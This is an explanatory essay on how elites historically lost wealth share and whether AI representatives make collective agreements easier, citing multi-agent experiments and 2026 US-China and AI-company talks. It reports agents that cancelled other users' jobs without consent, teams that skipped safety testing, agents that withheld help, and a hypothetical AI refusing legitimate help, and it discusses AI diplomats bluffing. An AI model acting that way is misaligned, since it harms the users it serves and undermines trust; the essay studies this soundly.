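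Old fortunes can shrink while wealth becomes more unequal. According to a summary by Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, Arnott and colleagues agreed that inequality had increased, but attributed the increase mainly to rising stock and property prices and very high pay at the top. Suppose the richest 1% own 30% of all wealth in one generation and 40% in the next, but half of the second group are newcomers. The top 1% has gained share as a group, even though many of the families previously in it have lost share.

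### War, revolution and plague

Large falls in inequality have usually been violent. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that four things have repeatedly reduced it: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. Wars destroy property and lead governments to tax the rich heavily. Revolutions take property directly, and when a state collapses, the rich lose the government that protected them. Plagues kill workers but leave land and buildings standing. After the Black Death, labour was scarce in much of Europe, so landowners had to compete for workers, who could demand better pay.

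Ager and colleagues accept that war can change the distribution of wealth quickly, but their results suggest that families who lose their place at the top may soon regain it. Scheidel was describing the gap between rich and poor, which can change a great deal without changing who is rich. In the South, a white household at the 90th percentile had 14 times as much wealth as the median household in 1860 and 10 times as much in 1870, yet many of the leading families of 1900 had also been leading families before the war.

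The people at the bottom often gained less than the fall in inequality suggests. Once enslaved people were free to leave, planters had to offer them better terms than slavery. But proposals to give them land had failed by 1866. Most began their free lives with almost no flexible influence, while their former owners still had land, education and well-connected relatives.

### When land lost its weight

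A class can lose share even if its members keep everything they own. Farmland made up more than half of Britain's national wealth around 1700 but makes up only a few per cent today, according to Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's long-run figures. Housing, factories and financial investments took its place.

Suppose a nobility owns half of all farmland and nothing else, and farmland falls from 60% of national wealth to 2%. The nobility's share of wealth falls from 30% to 1%, although it has sold no land. If total wealth grows 50-fold over the same period, its land is worth two thirds more than before, so the nobles are richer than their ancestors despite their much smaller share. Landowners can also become poorer in absolute terms, as some did in Britain when cheap American grain reached Europe in the late nineteenth century and rents fell.

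The nobles could have kept their share by selling some land and buying a little of every new industry. Many could not do this legally, because their families had arranged for estates to pass intact from one heir to the next. These arrangements stopped heirs from gambling away the land, but also from exchanging it for investments with better prospects.

*Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2019) measured a decline in the relative wealth of Swedish nobles, using lists of what more than 200 nobles owned at death in each of 1750, 1800, 1850 and 1900. Nobles were less than 0.5% of the population, but in 1750 they held 29% of private wealth, which made the average noble about 60 times as rich as the average person. By 1900 this advantage had shrunk, and wealth varied much more among nobles. Some great landowners were still among the richest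 people in Sweden, while many other nobles were no richer than the average Swede.

*Wealth inequality in Sweden, 1750–1900* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2018) found that inequality gradually increased over this period. The nobility was therefore losing ground to newly rich commoners more than to the poor. It also lost political power in 1866, when Sweden abolished the old parliament in which nobles had their own chamber.

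The Swedish results support Barnett's point that a class can decline without its members being ruined, since some nobles remained enormously rich. But an average can hide how badly the worst-off fared. If humanity kept a comfortable amount of wealth while its share declined, that wealth might also end up with a few families.

### What aligned AI would change

Past elites usually lost share slowly, and we can learn more about AI from why they lost it than from how fast. One reason is that they found it hard to copy other people's successful strategies. A landowner in 1800 who wanted to profit from cotton mills had to find a trustworthy expert, or learn an unfamiliar business while running an estate. Aligned AI would remove most of that difficulty, which would bring b closer to 1 and make shares more stable than they have been.

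Cheaply copied AI would also make lost wealth harder to regain. The grandchildren of Chinese landlords recovered partly through skills and hard work, but these would earn people little if AI did most jobs. Aligned AI could therefore protect the shares of people who keep their property while making a single large loss permanent.

Fortunes also shrink because heirs often have different goals from the people who made the money. Some spend it, some give it away, and some don't want to run the family business. A founder could instruct an aligned AI to manage a fortune for centuries and pay the heirs only a small allowance, if the law permitted it. Suppose this raised b from 0.75 to 0.95. After five generations, a family that started 100 times as rich as average would still be about 35 times as rich, instead of three times. But if the AI serves each heir in turn, it will help extravagant heirs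 spend the fortune.

Faster growth would also separate two causes of decline that used to occur together, inheritance and the rise of new industries. Heirs replace their parents about every 30 years however fast the economy grows, but new industries displace old ones as it expands. At 2% annual growth, an economy takes about 175 years to grow 32-fold, and a fortune passes to new heirs about six times in that period. If output doubled every year, the same growth would take five years, and most fortunes wouldn't be inherited even once. Inheritance would cause almost no losses in that time, but an owner who held the wrong assets could lose as much in those five years as the European nobility lost over several generations.

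The greatest difference is that past elites depended on other people's labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that dependence. Strikes and labour shortages would then threaten owners' shares less, and everyone else would lose one of the few peaceful ways to increase their own. For example, a plague that killed people but left the machines running would no longer raise wages much.

Owners would still need the law to protect them. Southern slaveholders and Chinese landlords lost their property within a few years once governments turned against them, and good investment advice would not have prevented the loss. Owners with enough automated weapons might be able to resist a government, whereas earlier elites had to persuade other people to fight for them.

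When merchants and industrialists overtook Europe's landed families, many nobles married into newly rich families, exchanging a title for a share of the wealth, and their grandchildren belonged to both classes. People who lost their share of influence to unaligned AI could not rejoin the winners this way, so the recoveries of past elites are weak evidence that humanity could regain what it had lost.

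## Whether personal AI representatives make collective agreements easier

People who might never regain a lost share of influence have a strong reason to agree on limits before they lose it. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* left open whether AI would help them do so. The question is whether collective action problems, in which each party gains by not holding back while the others do, get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

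The author imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might instead rush to make binding commitments before their rivals did, or use other strategies that prevented a settlement. Less sophisticated diplomats might reject a complicated power-sharing deal on the grounds that it might eventually leave their states with no power.

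Suppose two such states each end up with 100 units if neither arms and 90 if both do. If only one arms, it gets 110 and the other gets 70. Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, but the competition is negative-sum because arming lowers their combined total. If they copy each other perfectly, both still end up with 90, so the diplomats' task is to get both to 100.

### Why agreement might get easier

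Negotiation would take much less time and effort with AI. A treaty that covers ten issues, with five options for each, has nearly ten million possible versions. Human delegations can discuss only a few of them, but AI diplomats could compare them all and look for one that both sides prefer to an arms race.

Better forecasts could prevent wars that start because both sides expect to win. Suppose two states are contesting 100 units, a war would destroy 10 and leave the winner with 90, and each state thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Each then expects 54 units from war, and no division of 100 units can give both that much. If both accepted a good forecast that their chances were even, each would expect 45 units from war and would prefer an equal split, which gives each 50.

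AI might also make promises easier to check, for instance by comparing satellite images with factory records. In the arms race, suppose a state that arms secretly gets 110 if it goes undetected, but if inspectors find out, the agreement collapses and both states get 90. The state then gains by cheating only if the chance of detection is below 50%. But AI could also make cheating more rewarding. If a secret lead were worth 190 instead of 110, inspectors would need a 90% chance of detecting it to deter cheating.

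Finally, AI advisers could warn people about losses they hadn't foreseen. Greenblatt's argument that people would ask their AI before giving up control relies on such warnings, though he acknowledged that coordination problems might be different. The two states in the arms race already know that arming makes them both poorer, so a warning wouldn't help them much. One of the paper's authors also questioned who would ask their AI, and imagined one that told its user the government needed massive reform, said it couldn't legally help, and offered mental health advice instead.

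### Why agreement might get harder

Accurate forecasts need good information, and rivals have reasons to hide what they know. A state that reveals a secret weapon may convince its rival not to fight, but it also helps the rival prepare a defence. A smarter diplomat would be better at both spotting bluffs and bluffing. The two sides could show their secrets to a shared AI that reported only the odds, but both would have to trust it.

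Clever negotiators may also race to commit first. Suppose peace would leave two states 100 units to divide, while continued arming would leave each with 30. If one state's negotiator irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 65, the other state must choose between 35 and 30. If both negotiators commit at once, no deal is possible. If neither can see the other's choice, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike has each commit 75% of the time. Talks then fail 56% of the time, and each state gets about 39 units on average, compared with 50 from an even split.

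Making both diplomats faster doesn't solve this problem. They might solve it if they could inspect each other's code, because each could then commit to an even split on condition that the other did the same.

Mohseni's worry about promises that a rising party can later break is harder to address. Suppose two states divide 100 units a year for ten years. The declining state could force a showdown now and expect to get 45 units a year. If it waits two years, its rival will be strong enough to cut its share to 20 units a year. Even if the rival gave up everything in the first two years, the declining state would get 2 × 100 + 8 × 20 = 360 units over the decade, compared with 450 from the showdown. Both states might prefer a fixed split of 50 units each a year, but they would need a way to enforce it from year three, when the rival could break it.

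AI systems that neither side could alter might enforce such a treaty. However, states may also use AI to make their own military decisions, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation. Even if a state let inspectors count its missiles, a rival could still be unsure how that state's AI would use them.

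One state's diplomat may be much more capable than another's, whereas the original question was about everyone getting smarter together. The weaker diplomat can't tell whether a clause in a long treaty will ruin its state twenty years later, so refusing to sign may be sensible. Simple terms, such as an equal limit on weapons, might then be easier to accept than a more efficient deal that only one side fully understands.

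### What happens when each user has a separate agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) offers some experimental evidence. It compares a coordinator, a single AI agent that serves everyone sharing something scarce, with a team, in which each person has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. The researchers ran most of their 77 scenarios 20 times for each arrangement.

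The scenarios covered four settings. Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs, programmers tried to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordered food or booked travel together. The table shows results for two Claude models in three of these settings. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third shows how often the agents booked an urgent patient in time and also found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

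| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

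Many of these failures had little to do with conflicting interests. When the research team grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of reruns with this rule, compared with 46% without it.

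Other simple rules worked even better. At the clinic, the Opus 5 team was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised its success to 95%, well above the coordinator's. In the research setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator too. But the researchers imposed these rules and leaders from outside, and rival states have nobody to do that.

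In the research setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A group can therefore get more out of a shared resource because some members take it from others, so a high total doesn't prove that the members reached a good agreement.

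Messages between agents don't always help. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents playing nations had more stable dealings when they could send one short, non-binding message before each move. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't message each other, compared with about 70% when they could. Even without messages, they could read shared notes about patients.

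### Whether more capable agents cooperate better

Agents can fail together even when they all have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

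The teams' software missed more cases than the single agents' software. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and at most 5 for the two weakest. But when the same models built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in keeping out misinformation, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models therefore didn't consistently make teams safer or less safe.

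Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and nobody takes charge of the whole. Teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Adjusting for these differences reduced the estimated gap across all five models from 24 points to 4. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Diplomats who each negotiated one part of a treaty could make the same mistake if nobody checked whether the whole treaty would prevent a war.

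Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten AI agents held different pieces of information, needed one another's pieces to finish tasks, and could share them without losing anything. The researchers told them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. When the software answered every request for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its agents could do the work but often didn't help each other. Across eight models, capability had almost no correlation with performance, although that sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

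These were models from 2025, and a company's training methods may matter more than a model's general ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference between the most and least cooperative models. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. If that continues, developers could train more cooperative representatives, but a user in a competitive world might prefer one that concedes less.

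Better information can also make a group do worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers warned every agent that others might follow a routing tip, the agents avoided the road they expected to be busy and crowded onto the other. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the humans' 44.

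The agents failed partly because they reasoned alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that a small difference between agents can help. Groups of nine Gemini agents completed an average of 5.0 of the eight possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, but only to 5.5 when all nine received the same number. If most states used AI diplomats built on the same few models, the diplomats might need similar ways to avoid all making the same move.

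A longer memory also has mixed effects. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports on models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. One small OpenAI model cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% of the time when it could see eighty. Llama 3.3 always cooperated in both cases.

There is also some evidence that AI representatives help. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reviews experiments in which a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough to prevent it, and notes that people who delegated to artificial agents succeeded more often. But it also cites a simulation in which AI agents overused a resource open to everyone.

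### Agreements that someone enforces

The most encouraging results come from experiments with binding rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games where selfish choices hurt the group. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

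Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 from defecting. Each player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

In the experiment, each agent proposed a contract and the group voted on the proposals. In other runs, the agents proposed a mediator that could choose moves for anyone who delegated to it. The table gives the average result on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most.

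| Rule | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7% | 2% |
| Players change partners but see detailed histories | 23% | – |
| Players keep the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the last column, users copy whatever has worked for others, which is a form of strategy-stealing. Copying made cooperation nearly universal when the rules rewarded cooperating and nearly eliminated it when they didn't. The effect of smarter representatives may therefore depend more on whether anyone can enforce the agreements they sign than on how cooperative they are.

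Tewolde and colleagues built that enforcement into their experiments. The agents wrote the terms but couldn't break them, so nobody had to build a court or fear that a growing rival would ignore it. The agents also played only short games for points. None of these experiments let agents create their own institutions and then live under them for years, as the states in the arms race would have to do.

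### The US and China

Governments and companies made several attempts to agree on limits in late 2026. In September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel to communicate about serious incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI.

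In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell an officer who makes a decision from one who approves whatever the AI recommends.

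The same week, the US tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Chinese university, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the talks and said China had not yet published a clear agenda for them.

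AI diplomats could help with some of this by drafting a definition of an incident or explaining technical questions to politicians. At a meeting in Geneva in 2024, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. But clearer communication wouldn't stop each country from wanting to stay ahead or catch up. The two governments may share an interest in avoiding accidents and still disagree about any limit that would change their relative positions.

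### Proposals from AI companies

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could use to coordinate a slowdown (Kahn, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked companies to agree on limits to AI's abilities and to require safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

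The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that nobody can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the measure, because the two companies use different private code. On OpenAI's code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for models that began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI's proposals also don't name an outside body to check them.

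Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that companies could obey the limit and still make their models more capable. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and a company could put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same score, about 0.904, but ratings of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of capability. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

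Even a perfect measure wouldn't treat all companies equally. Suppose one company reaches the limit in March, its rival reaches it in September, and both must wait until December. The leader loses its six-month lead, while the rival loses only three months of progress. If each company instead paused for three months from the same date, the gap would stay the same. Companies that all want a slowdown can therefore still disagree about which kind. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

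### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure what fraction of the available gain a group of AI representatives secures:

fraction secured = (result − result with no deal) / (best joint result − result with no deal)

If the two states in the arms race ended up with 96 units each, they would have secured (96 − 90) / (100 − 90), or 60%, of the possible gain. Researchers could give the agents different users, let them design and pay for their own inspections and penalties, and let one side grow stronger during the experiment. They could then repeat it with more capable agents on both sides. If the fraction rose, that would suggest that agreements get easier as everyone gets smarter. If it fell because the agents hid more information or raced to commit, that would support the fear that agreements get harder.

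They should also run the experiment with only one side's agent improved, and record how each agreement divides the gain. A skilled diplomat might secure the whole gain but take nearly all of it for one state. If the fraction rose only when researchers supplied binding contracts, as in *CoopEval*, the main obstacle would be building an enforcer that rival parties trust.

Real agreements could provide stronger evidence. The US and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident, and one of them could then report an incident that embarrassed it. AI companies could run the same secret test on one another's models under outside supervision. The strongest evidence would be a company stopping at an agreed limit while a rival was close behind, because that is when it would have the most to gain from continuing.
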